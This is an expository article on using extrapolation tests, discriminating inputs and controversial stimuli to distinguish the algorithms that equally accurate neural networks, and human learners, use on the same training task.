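# Using extrapolation to tell apart models that fit the same training task

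## Why networks with the same training score can differ

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a researcher supplies examples of a task and a loss, which is a formula for how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. An optimiser then changes the weights in many small steps that tend to lower the loss, a process called gradient descent. Training produces a single set of weights, but no description of how the network gets from input to output. For most tasks, many different sets of weights reach the same low loss.

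Those sets of weights may carry out the task by different methods. One way to find out which method a network uses is to run it on inputs where the methods give different answers. These inputs usually lie outside the training data, because all the methods give correct answers on the training data.

### What a held-out test measures

A network can memorise its training examples, so researchers also score it on examples they kept back. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) describe the usual workflow in *Predicting is not Understanding*. The researcher splits the data at random into a training part and a validation part, chooses a network design, minimises the average loss on the training part, and uses the validation score to refine the design and settings. Because the split is random, both parts come from the training distribution, which is the range and mix of inputs the network trains on.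 Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution, and all others are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

A held-out score estimates only average performance on new inputs from the training distribution. If two networks agree on every input that distribution can produce and disagree elsewhere, they will get the same score on any held-out sample, however large. Teney and colleagues use the example of photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds appear in nature. A network can label these correctly by the object or by the background. A photograph of a bird in a street would show which method a network uses, but the held-out set contains almost none.

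An interpolation test uses new inputs within the training range, while an extrapolation test uses inputs or trial conditions outside the training distribution. For a network trained on delays of 5 to 20 time steps, a delay of 12 tests interpolation and a delay of 40 tests extrapolation.

Interpolation and extrapolation also have a stricter geometric meaning. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count an input as interpolation only if it falls inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is roughly 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. By this definition nearly every test photograph is extrapolation,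 including the ones that networks classify well, so the definition is little help in telling networks apart. The looser sense, in which a named feature of the task goes beyond its training range or mix, is more useful here.

### Functions, algorithms and the networks that run them

A function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure for computing a function, and one function can have many algorithms. For example, a table of memorised sums and the school method of adding in columns agree on all hundred pairs of single digits, but the table has no entry for 12 + 7. Rival algorithms are different procedures that all give correct answers on the training distribution, as these two do for a network trained on single-digit sums. A discriminating input, such as 12 + 7, is one on which at least two rivals give different answers.

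An extrapolation test can distinguish two algorithms only if they give different answers on some input. Counting up on one's fingers and adding in columns are different algorithms, but they give the same answer to every sum, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. To distinguish algorithms like these, a researcher has to look inside the network.

Inductive bias and the seed both affect which of the rival models a training run produces. Inductive bias means the properties of a learning procedure, such as the network design and the optimiser, that determine which of the possible models it returns for a given dataset. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different weights. Researchers therefore often train many networks independently on the same task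 and study them together as a population.

Two designs matter most for the experiments on this subject. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries forward a state, a list of numbers that gives the activity of its neurons. In the common form that Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, use, the new state is

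h(t) = tanh(W_h h(t−1) + W_x x(t) + b),

where x(t) is the current input, W_h and W_x are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps each value between −1 and 1. Whatever the network retains about the past is in h. A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes in a whole sequence at once and updates a list of numbers for every position through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention head computes, for each position, how much weight to give to other positions, and brings in a weighted mix of the information stored there.

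### A network with two neurons

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a recurrent network small enough to follow completely. Its state is a pair of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), which changes continuously in time:

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x), with x(0) = (1, 0).

The term −x makes each neuron's activity fade. W holds four weights, through which each neuron drives itself and the other one. Written out, the two rates of change are

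dx₁/dt = −x₁ + w₁₁ tanh(x₁) + w₁₂ tanh(x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + w₂₁ tanh(x₁) + w₂₂ tanh(x₂).

The task is to be at (0, 1) at time T = 10, and the loss is half the squared distance from that target:

L = ½ ‖x(10) − (0, 1)‖².

This formula uses only the state at one instant, so L does not depend on where the state was at time 9 or where it goes at time 11.

Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 of these networks from random starts, drawing each of the four weights evenly from between −1.5 and 1.5. The trained networks differed in kind, and the paper examines three examples:

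- One has a stable fixed point near the target. A fixed point is a state at which the activity stays put, and a stable one pulls in nearby states. With w₁₂ = 0 and w₂₂ ≈ 1.31, for instance, the target itself is a fixed point, because 1.31 × tanh(1) ≈ 1 and both rates of change are then zero.
- Another has a limit cycle, a closed loop that the activity repeats. The loop runs close to the target, and the state is passing that part of it at time 10.
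- In the remaining example the activity is a transient. It swells, goes through the target at time 10 and then decays towards (0, 0).

The loss can't be used to rank these networks, because each is close to (0, 1) at time 10. Running them for longer shows how they differ. The fixed-point network stays near the target, the limit-cycle network leaves it and returns on every cycle, and the transient network fades to zero. Although the starting state and weights are unchanged, the longer run tests extrapolation because training never covered any time after 10.

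Turner and colleagues also analysed a simpler linear version, in which the state moves in discrete steps by the rule x(t+1) = W x(t) and must reach (0, 1) at step 2. Readers can check the following three solutions by hand.

| Rows of W | Step 1 | Step 2 (target) | Step 3 | Step 8 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | stays |
| (1, −1) and (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | repeats every six steps |
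| (0, 0) and (2, 0.5) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.016) | halves at each step |

All three have a loss of exactly zero. One extra step tells them apart. A test at step 8 alone would not, because the repeating network is back at the target by then and looks the same as the one that stays. Being outside the training range is not enough to make a trial informative. (Strictly, the loop in the linear version is not a limit cycle, since nearby states follow loops of their own. The curve of tanh is what allows a loop to attract its neighbours.)

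In the full experiment, a flat plane through the three examples accounts for 94% of the variance in weights among all the trained solutions, so a two-dimensional map can show most of the variation. Some solutions form separate regions, and a network's starting weights largely determine which one it reaches. Others lie along a continuous band that crosses a bifurcation, a point where a small change in the weights changes the kind of motion. Two networks can therefore be connected by a path of equally good solutions and still behave differently after time 10.

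The choice of activation function matters too. ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. When it replaced tanh, no network converged to a limit cycle, and the activity of some grew without bound after the trial. This is an example of inductive bias, because the activation function changed which solutions were available even though the task and loss stayed the same.

### The same freedom in larger networks

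Turner and colleagues also found similar variety beyond two-neuron networks, in three larger timing and memory tasks. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025) reports a close parallel in networks of 100 neurons trained to keep their output at 0 during a delay and then raise it to 1 for a short response period. Some networks did this with a limit cycle. Others used slow points, regions of the state space where activity changes slowly enough to span the delay. Both kinds produced equivalent results during the trial. After it ended, the limit-cycle networks repeated the same sequence, while the slow-point networks settled into constant activity.

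Which mechanism appeared depended partly on the training setup. Larger learning rates (bigger steps by the optimiser) favoured limit cycles, and so did a small change to the task, adding a 30-millisecond period after the response. One network began with slow points and moved to a limit cycle during training, so the mechanism a researcher finds can depend on when they stop training.

A little algebra shows why there is so much room. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, consider a linear network that receives a brief pulse of size z and has to output z after a delay τ. For all values of z at once, this comes down to one equation,

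cᵀ e^((W − I)τ) b = 1,

where b carries the input in, c reads the output out, W holds the connections between neurons, and I is the identity matrix. With 100 neurons there are 10,200 weights and a single condition on them. Gradient descent acts as the tiebreaker. From small starting weights it finds a solution that holds the value in one slowly changing pattern of activity. Other solutions pass the signal along a chain of patterns and amplify it just in time for the readout, and ordinary training tends to miss them.

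A population of networks trained from different seeds may miss solutions that the training method does not favour. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalises each new network for resembling earlier ones. The resulting networks did not use fixed points to store information, and they sometimes performed better than the usual kind in difficult out-of-distribution conditions.

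### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) grouped these observations under one name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with similarly good held-out performance. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on other distributions, because the pipeline has no basis for returning one rather than another.

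Their simplest illustration was a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 fits them as well as a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, since both give 0.3. The authors showed that two such fits can predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

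The paper distinguished underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which a network scores best by relying on a shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, and a network trained on such photographs scores best if it uses the ink. Every retrained copy should then have the same flaw. With underspecification, the copies differ from one another. To look for it, the researchers retrained the same model many times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, and measured how much the copies differed.

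In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary held-out photographs the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as wide. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its score on the altered ones. This wider spread is the evidence for underspecification, while the lower average shows that all the copies did badly on pixelated images. Changing the brightness instead gave a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. They reported further cases in medical imaging and among fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT.

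More recent models show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model on 460 hours of recordings six times, with a different random seed each time. On held-out speech from the same source, the word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that had scored best on the original source scored worst. With 960 hours of more varied training speech, the seed had less influence on the gaps in accuracy between groups of speakers, though some remained.

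In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of cities, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then trained each network further to give the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The median network got 89% of new examples of that kind right. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the networks. Choosing the networks with the lowest original loss would not have helped, because only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best.

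Some tasks leave networks more freedom than others in how they solve them. Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, stopped each at a fixed loss for its task, and then doubled the length of the trial or the delay. OOD error varied less between networks when the task had more input and output channels, and when the networks were larger. In a later summary under the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) report that training which reshaped internal features more strongly made networks' internal dynamics more alike across seeds but their OOD behaviour less alike. Networks with similar internal dynamics therefore won't necessarily extrapolate in the same way.

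### The question and the order of work

An extrapolation test is useful when a researcher can name two or more algorithms that all fit the training data but give different outputs on other inputs. The researcher can then test which algorithm a trained network behaves like on those inputs or, for a population of networks, what share behaves like each.

The researcher first describes the rival algorithms precisely enough to predict their outputs for any input, then works out where their predictions differ and chooses test conditions there that change as little else as possible. After training a population of networks with different seeds and checking that they match in-distribution, the researcher tests each one on enough trials to separate a consistent pattern from noise, and compares its answers with the predictions, allowing for the possibility that none of them fits. Finally, the researcher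 examines the networks' internals. In a recurrent network, this can mean searching for the fixed point or limit cycle that the behaviour implies. In a transformer, it can mean ablation, disabling a part such as an attention head to see whether the behaviour depends on it.

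## Naming the rival algorithms and finding where they disagree

The first step in planning an extrapolation test is to list the rival algorithms and find where their outputs differ. A researcher can do this before training any networks.

The list usually includes the rule the researcher hopes the network will learn, memorisation of the training examples, and some simpler rules that are right only within the training range. Each entry has to specify an output even for inputs that aren't in memory, so "the network memorises" is too vague and could be replaced with "the network repeats the stored answer for the nearest training example".

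### Discriminating inputs

Call the rivals A₁, A₂, … Aₙ, and let Aᵢ(x) be the output of rival i on input x. The discriminating set for a pair of rivals contains every input on which they disagree:

D(i, j) = {x : Aᵢ(x) ≠ Aⱼ(x)}.

A complete test needs at least one input from every pair's set. Three rivals make three pairs, and a single input can cover them all if each rival gives a different output for it. If the set for some pair is empty, as it is for counting on fingers and adding in columns, no input can cover that pair.

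Networks and people rarely give exactly the output a rule predicts, so when the answers are numbers, the rival rules' predictions should differ by more than the usual error in the answers. When the answers are only yes or no, as with the bracket-matching rules in a later case, two rivals can agree on many inputs by chance.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why other inputs are no use for choosing between rivals. Once the network has given a response r, the odds between two rivals are

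P(Aᵢ | r) / P(Aⱼ | r) = [P(Aᵢ) / P(Aⱼ)] × [P(r | Aᵢ) / P(r | Aⱼ)].

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. The second compares how likely the response was under each rival. If both rivals make the same prediction, with the same scatter around it, the second fraction is 1 whatever the network does, and the odds don't change. Even an input far outside the training range that most networks get wrong doesn't help to choose between two rivals that predict the same answer, right or wrong. A response that no rival predicts counts against the whole list, but it doesn't favour one rival over another.

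### A model design: people learning functions

A psychology experiment by DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), reported in *Extrapolation*, follows these steps closely enough to serve as a template. The researchers wanted to know whether people who learn how one quantity depends on another store examples or work out a rule. Like someone studying a trained network, they controlled the training examples and could see the answers, but not the method behind them.

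Each of 108 undergraduates saw a horizontal bar whose length showed the amount of an unknown "Substance X", on a scale from 0 to 100. They set the length of a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, to predict the level of arousal it would cause. In the 200 training trials, the amounts lay between 30 and 70, and a third bar showed the correct answer after each prediction. The participants then did 45 transfer trials with new amounts and no feedback, 15 below the training range, 15 inside it and 15 above it.

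One third of the participants learned a linear function, y = 2.2x + 30. Another third learned an exponential function that climbs quickly and then levels off. The rest learned a quadratic function, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, an upside-down U that peaks at x = 50. The researchers also varied how many different amounts appeared in training (8, 20 or 50), because people might memorise a short list but look for a rule in a long one. The number of amounts had no reliable effect on learning or transfer.

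Three simple rival algorithms for this task are all correct on the training amounts. The first applies the learned rule everywhere. The second continues in a straight line from the edge of the training range, and the third repeats the stored answer for the nearest training amount.

Suppose the test amount is 90. For the linear function, the learned rule gives 2.2 × 90 + 30 = 228. Straight-line extrapolation also gives 228, because the function is a straight line. The nearest stored answer, from x = 70, is 2.2 × 70 + 30 = 184.

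For the quadratic function, the learned rule gives 210 − 40²/12, or about 77. The nearest stored answer is 210 − 20²/12, or about 177. The slope of the curve at x = 70 is −2 × 20/12, or about −3.33, so a straight line from that point falls about 67 over the next 20 units, to 110.

| Training function | Test amount | Learned rule | Straight line | Nearest stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90 | 228 | 228 | 184 |
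| Quadratic | 71 | 173 | 173 | 177 |
| Quadratic | 80 | 135 | 143 | 177 |
| Quadratic | 90 | 77 | 110 | 177 |
| Quadratic | 99 | 10 | 80 | 177 |

A test at 90 separates all three rivals when the trained function is quadratic, but no test amount separates the learned rule from the straight line when it is linear. With the quadratic function, the predictions of those two rivals differ by (x − 70)²/12 at amount x, which is small just above 70 and grows quickly. At 71, all three predictions are within 4 units of one another. The participants' average error on new amounts inside the training range was 3.2 units, so a trial at 71 would reveal very little about which rival is right, even though 71 is outside that range.

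We can measure how informative a trial is by how much it reduces uncertainty about which algorithm produced the answers. With three equally likely algorithms, that uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If answers contained no errors, a quadratic trial at 90 would remove all of it. A linear trial at 90 would remove 0.92 bits on average, because it can only distinguish the nearest-answer method from the other two. A trial on a training amount would remove none.

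Researchers in other fields choose experiments in a similar way. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) describes experimental designs for mathematical biology that make competing models' predictions differ as much as possible. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) defines the information gap, a measure of how well an experiment could separate two hypotheses about what sensory neurons encode. Computing it requires a reasonable model of how those neurons respond, just as calculating the figures above requires exact rules.

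### What the participants did

By the end of training, predictions were off by an average of 2.4 units on the 250-unit scale. Outside the training range, participants in all three groups gave answers well beyond any they had seen, and in the right direction. At both ends of the scale, their answers were consistently too low for the linear function and too high for the exponential and quadratic functions.

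The nearest-answer method can't explain answers so far beyond the trained ones, and a correctly learned rule would not produce these errors. In the quadratic group, 29 of the 36 participants extrapolated at both ends. Their average answer was 62.6 at the bottom of the scale and 81.0 at the top. The correctly learned rule predicts about 10 at each end, and a straight line predicts about 80. The average at the top is close to the straight-line prediction, while the average at the bottom is between the two predictions but much nearer the straight line's.

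An average can hide a mixture of methods, so the researchers also looked at individuals. Some participants in the quadratic group followed the curve closely throughout the extrapolation range. Five extrapolated at the lower end but not the upper, and two did not extrapolate at all, giving nearly constant answers at levels they had learned in training. None of these differences was visible in training or on new amounts within the training range. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes a similar result with a V-shaped function, where everyone could interpolate but only some could extrapolate.

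In a second experiment, DeLosh and colleagues told 24 people only to learn each pair of values, without mentioning any relationship between them. The cover story was now about a plant hormone and plant height. The participants extrapolated the quadratic function in nearly the same way as before, so the result did not depend on instructions to look for a rule.

### The four models

The paper compared four formal models with these results. The researchers fitted each model to the last 50 training trials and required an average error below 1.2 units. All four passed, with errors between 0.75 and 1.14, so training performance gave little reason to prefer any of them. The researchers then compared the models' predictions for the transfer trials, without refitting the models to the transfer answers.

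Two were rule models. The polynomial model learns an equation of the form y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² + …, adjusting the coefficients after each trial. It reproduced the linear and quadratic functions perfectly outside the training range, so it made none of the errors that people made. The log-polynomial model does the same with the logarithms of both quantities. It made errors, but often in the opposite direction from people's. For example, its answers were too high at the upper end of the linear function, where people's were too low.

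The associative-learning model (ALM) has no rule. It has a node for each possible input and each possible answer, and it learns the strength of the links between them. An input X activates input node i by an amount

aᵢ(X) = exp(−γ (X − Xᵢ)²),

where Xᵢ is the node's own value and γ controls how quickly the activation falls off with distance. The model's answer is an average of the possible answers, weighted by how strongly the links activate them. Beyond the training range, most of the activation comes through the nearest trained inputs, so the answers stay close to those at the edge.

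The extrapolation-association model (EXAM) learns in the same way as ALM but constructs its answer differently. It matches the test input X to a trained input Xᵢ, recalls the answers for Xᵢ and its two neighbours, and draws a line:

answer = Y(Xᵢ) + [Y(Xᵢ₊₁) − Y(Xᵢ₋₁)] / [Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₁] × (X − Xᵢ).

Y(Xᵢ) is the recalled answer for Xᵢ. The highest trained input has no neighbour above it, so Xᵢ replaces Xᵢ₊₁ and the slope is computed from the two highest trained inputs. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues give a separate formula for each of these cases in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*.

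This detail changes the predictions. The figure of 110 at x = 90 assumes the slope of the curve exactly at 70. Participants who trained on eight amounts had 64 and 69.5 as their last two, and a line through those points reaches 121 if the recalled answers are accurate. With 20 training amounts, the last two were 68.5 and 70, and the line reaches about 112. With 50 amounts, it reaches 111. Straight-line extrapolation can therefore give predictions 10 units apart, and the researcher has to settle which one applies before comparing it with data.

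EXAM came closest to the participants' overall pattern but fit less well at the lower end of the linear function. Its explanation of the linear results also depends on incomplete learning. Inputs at the edge of the training range have trained neighbours on only one side, so the model learns them more slowly. Its recalled answers there are slightly too low, and extrapolation magnifies the error. When the researchers used the same faster-learning settings for all three functions, EXAM produced a straight line for the linear function and no longer matched the participants' underestimates.

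The researchers also checked that the losing models had not failed just because of a poorly chosen setting. They ran ALM with values of γ from 0.003 to 3.0, and none produced much extrapolation. They tried polynomials up to the tenth power, and none made the errors that people made. A rival with adjustable settings is a family of algorithms with a range of predictions for each input. An input rules out the whole family only if the observed answer lies outside that range.

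Experiments on learning speed could not have told the models apart so easily. Busemeyer and colleagues showed that ALM, given a starting bias towards rising straight lines, reproduces the order in which people find functions hard to learn, with linear functions easiest, then quadratic ones, then repeating waves. It also learns faster from an orderly sequence of examples, an effect that earlier researchers had taken as a sign that people test hypotheses. The associative model and the rule models could both account for such findings, but their predictions differed outside the training range.

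EXAM did better than three alternatives, but that doesn't show that people use its algorithm, because a better one may be missing from the list. Errors outside the training range also don't prove that a participant failed to grasp the function, as *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* points out. Researchers still use extrapolation to test newer models. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) takes a model that learned from prediction problems generated by a language model, about 75% of them linear. It gives this model examples of a linear function between 30 and 70 and compares its extrapolations with people's.

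### When the rivals are trained networks

Sometimes the rivals are trained networks, and nobody can write down the rules they follow. Researchers can still find inputs on which the networks disagree by running them and searching. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) developed this approach in *Controversial stimuli* to compare networks as models of human vision. A controversial stimulus is an input, here an image, to which two or more networks give clearly different responses. The researchers then showed the images to people to see which network's responses were closest to the human responses.

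Take two networks, A and B, that recognise handwritten digits. The researcher wants an image that A classifies as a 7 and B as a 3. A simple score for an image x is

c(x) = min{p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x)},

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability that A gives to there being a 7 in the image. Taking the minimum means that the score is high only if both networks are confident. In this experiment, however, a network could report several digits in one image, so A might have detected a 3 as well. The full score excludes that:

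c(x) = min{p_A(7 | x), 1 − p_A(3 | x), p_B(3 | x), 1 − p_B(7 | x)}.

Suppose A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.02 to a 3, while B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.10 to a 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.90, and the score is 0.90. If B also gave 0.95 to a 7, the last term and the score would both drop to 0.05.

The search starts from an image of random noise and changes its pixels in small steps that raise the score, using a smooth approximation of the minimum. This is gradient ascent on the image, with the networks' weights held fixed. The researchers accepted images that scored at least 0.75. The search sometimes fails, and it must fail if both networks classify every image the same way.

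Because the two networks contradict each other on any such image, at least one must be wrong about it. The researcher can search for these images without knowing the right answers and collect human judgments afterward. Golan and colleagues describe the score as a practical substitute for the ideal method, which would choose each image by how much the response is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is correct. That calculation is very hard for these networks.

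The first experiment compared nine models trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Thirty people viewed 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of models, and 100 ordinary test images. For each image, they rated the probability that each digit was present. The researchers then measured the correlation between each person's ratings and each model's outputs.

The best model overall was generative, meaning it learns what images of each digit look like. Most of the others were discriminative, meaning they learn only to label images. But the discriminative models predicted human ratings better than the generative ones on the ordinary test images, so a comparison based only on those images would have favored the discriminative models.

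A second experiment used seven models that classify small photographs, and two groups of 30 people. The model that best predicted people's ratings combined generative and discriminative training. On the controversial images alone, however, its lead over networks trained to resist small malicious changes to an image was not significant. In both experiments, the average of the other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

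When the search compared two ordinary discriminative networks, it usually produced images that looked meaningless to people. One network confidently detected a 7, the other a 3, and the human judges saw neither. Such an image is evidence against both networks as models of human vision, but it gives no reason to prefer either. Kriegeskorte accepts this in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, adding that researchers usually find all their current models are wrong.

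### Keeping the inputs natural

One way to avoid meaningless inputs is to search real data for examples on which the models disagree. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) did this with nine language models, ranging from counts of two-word sequences to transformers. In the study, 100 English speakers chose which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. With random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices, because they all tended to rate the same sentence as more likely.

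The researchers then searched the same kind of text for pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite order. These natural pairs revealed many significant differences between the models. Artificial pairs, made by replacing words, separated the models further, though some were in very odd English. On these, the weakest scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. The transformer GPT-2 was the best of the nine in both tests.

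Another option is to search only among images that a generator can produce. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture, and the search adjusts those numbers instead of individual pixels. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a generator to make 1,008 images on which four image classifiers disagreed. Adversarial training had made all four resistant to small malicious changes in their inputs. Each image came with the labels that two disagreeing classifiers gave it, and ten people chose between them.

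People classified the images from this search consistently. The majority choice of the other nine judges predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. This answers much of the objection to the earlier, meaningless images. The classifiers, on images made to target them, matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. They did no better than chance even on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

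None of the four classifiers stood out in matching human choices. Their scores have to average about 50%, because each choice that matches one classifier goes against another, but a single classifier could still have scored high. In a simulation where one classifier's predictions determined the human choices, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

Targeting the images also exaggerates the usual gap between classifiers and people, although the gap is real. Reznik and colleagues tested each of four classifiers on images designed to make the other three disagree, and the classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 classifiers that weren't used to make the images averaged 67.3%, while pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time.

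A broader choice of ordinary inputs may sometimes be enough. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six networks with the same design but trained on different tasks, using facial similarity judgments from 864 people. On random frontal views of computer-generated faces, no two networks differed significantly. On controversial pairs of the same kind of face, two networks did clearly worse than the other four.

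On more photorealistic faces, however, a random sample was enough to show that one network was better than the other five. That network had trained to identify people in real photographs and had been among the weaker ones on random computer-generated faces in varied poses. A ranking from an extrapolation test may therefore hold only for the kind of input tested.

### Written rules or a search

Writing the rules down first lets researchers interpret a result as soon as they see it. If a network trained on the quadratic function answers 110 at x = 90, they know which rule that answer fits and can predict what the network should do at 80 and 99. The weakness is that the list may be incomplete, and researchers have no predictions for an algorithm they didn't think of.

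A search needs no list of rival algorithms and can find disagreements that a researcher would never have guessed, but it doesn't explain them. If one network classifies an image as a 7 and another classifies it as a 3, the two compute different functions, but the image doesn't show which features either relies on. The networks may not even differ in method. Reznik and colleagues had only one trained copy of each classifier, so they could not tell whether a disagreement came from the type of network or from a single training run.

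Searches also take more computation as the number of classes grows. Ten digits give 90 ordered pairs of classes for every pair of models, and a thousand classes give 999,000. Reznik and colleagues used only eight classes, which gave 56 pairs.

A researcher can combine the two approaches by searching for inputs on which two equally accurate networks disagree, then writing a rule that describes what those inputs have in common. The researcher then needs to test the rule on inputs that the search did not produce, because the rule was written to fit the ones it did.

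## Choosing the test conditions

After working out what each rival model predicts, the researcher has to decide how the test trials will differ from the training trials. The type of change determines which models the test can separate. The size of the change matters too, because a network tested far outside its training range may fail for reasons unrelated to its algorithm.

### Ways to leave the training distribution

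The simplest change extends one parameter, such as the length of a sequence, the duration of a delay or the amplitude of an input. Suppose a network learns to decide whether a string of up to 32 bits contains more 1s than 0s. One rival counts every bit, and another counts only the first 32. Given 64 bits, with 20 ones in the first half and 5 in the second, the full count finds more 0s and the limited count finds more 1s. Extending a parameter separates methods that work at any size from methods with a limit, such as a lookup table or a memory that fades. (A later case applies tests of duration and amplitude to recurrent networks.)

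Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, used the same majority task to compare theories instead of algorithms. They took seven theories of what transformers can compute and looked for tasks on which the theories' predictions differ. Three of the theories treat attention as picking out a fixed number of positions, which leaves no way to count over a whole string. These three therefore predict that majority is hard, while the other four predict that it isn't. The researchers trained small transformers on lengths of 8 to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256. Some solved the task at every length, which counts against the three theories on this point.

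Another option is to recombine familiar features, which separates methods that combine parts from methods that compare whole examples. Say a network that controls a toy arm learns the commands "red left", "red right" and "blue left", and the test command is "blue right". A method that handles the two words separately gets this right, while one that matches whole commands does what it learned for "blue left" or "red right". Because each word is familiar, the researcher can't easily blame a failure on strange inputs.

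A training set is ambiguous if two or more named rules give identical answers on it. If this happens because two cues both predicted the answer throughout training, the researcher can test the network on inputs where the cues conflict. In the earlier example of a bird photographed in a street, the object conflicts with the background. These tests separate models that rely on different features, but they can't show whether the network applies a rule to the feature it relies on or compares the photograph with similar ones from training.

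The researcher can also change the order or number of events in a trial, to separate methods that respond to the events themselves from methods that rely on a fixed schedule. Suppose that in every training trial a tone follows a warning light by one second, and the network has to respond at the tone. The network could be reacting to the tone, or it could be timing one second from the light. Playing the tone before the light would show which. A network trained to report the second of two letters could have learned to report either the second letter or the last one. Given K, M, R, the first method answers M and the other answers R.

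*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that a model trained to transform sequences of four letters still produced four letters when the input had five. Adding an item changes both the number of items and the length of the input. To find out which change caused a failure, the researcher needs some longer trials with the usual number of items, for instance ones padded with blanks.

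### A protocol for rules and exemplars

Psychologists have long distinguished classifying by a rule from classifying by similarity to remembered examples, or exemplars. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) turned this distinction into a protocol for machine learning.

In their illustration, the learner sees coloured shapes with made-up names. Green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", so colour determines the name and shape is a distractor. Separate learners train under three conditions, then all name the same new object, a green circle.

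| Training condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner's answer | Exemplar-based learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | dax or fep | dax or fep |
| Zero-shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | dax or fep, equally likely |

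In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well. The answer shows which feature the learner prefers, but not whether the learner uses rules or exemplars. People tend to prefer shape, so they would probably call the green circle a fep.

In the zero-shot condition, every training object is a diamond, so the circle is a new shape. Both kinds of learner should answer "dax", because colour is the only feature the test object shares with any example. This control checks whether the learner has picked up the colour difference and can cope with an unfamiliar shape.

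Partial exposure adds purple circles. A rule-based learner has now seen feps of both shapes, so it ignores shape and calls the green circle a "dax". The green circle shares one feature with the green diamond and one with the purple circle, so an exemplar-based learner has no reason to prefer either name.

The researchers kept the total number of examples the same across conditions and gave each name half of them. They then defined two measures, both using accuracy on the held-out combination:

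feature-level bias = (accuracy after cue conflict) − 0.5

EvR = (accuracy after zero-shot) − (accuracy after partial exposure).

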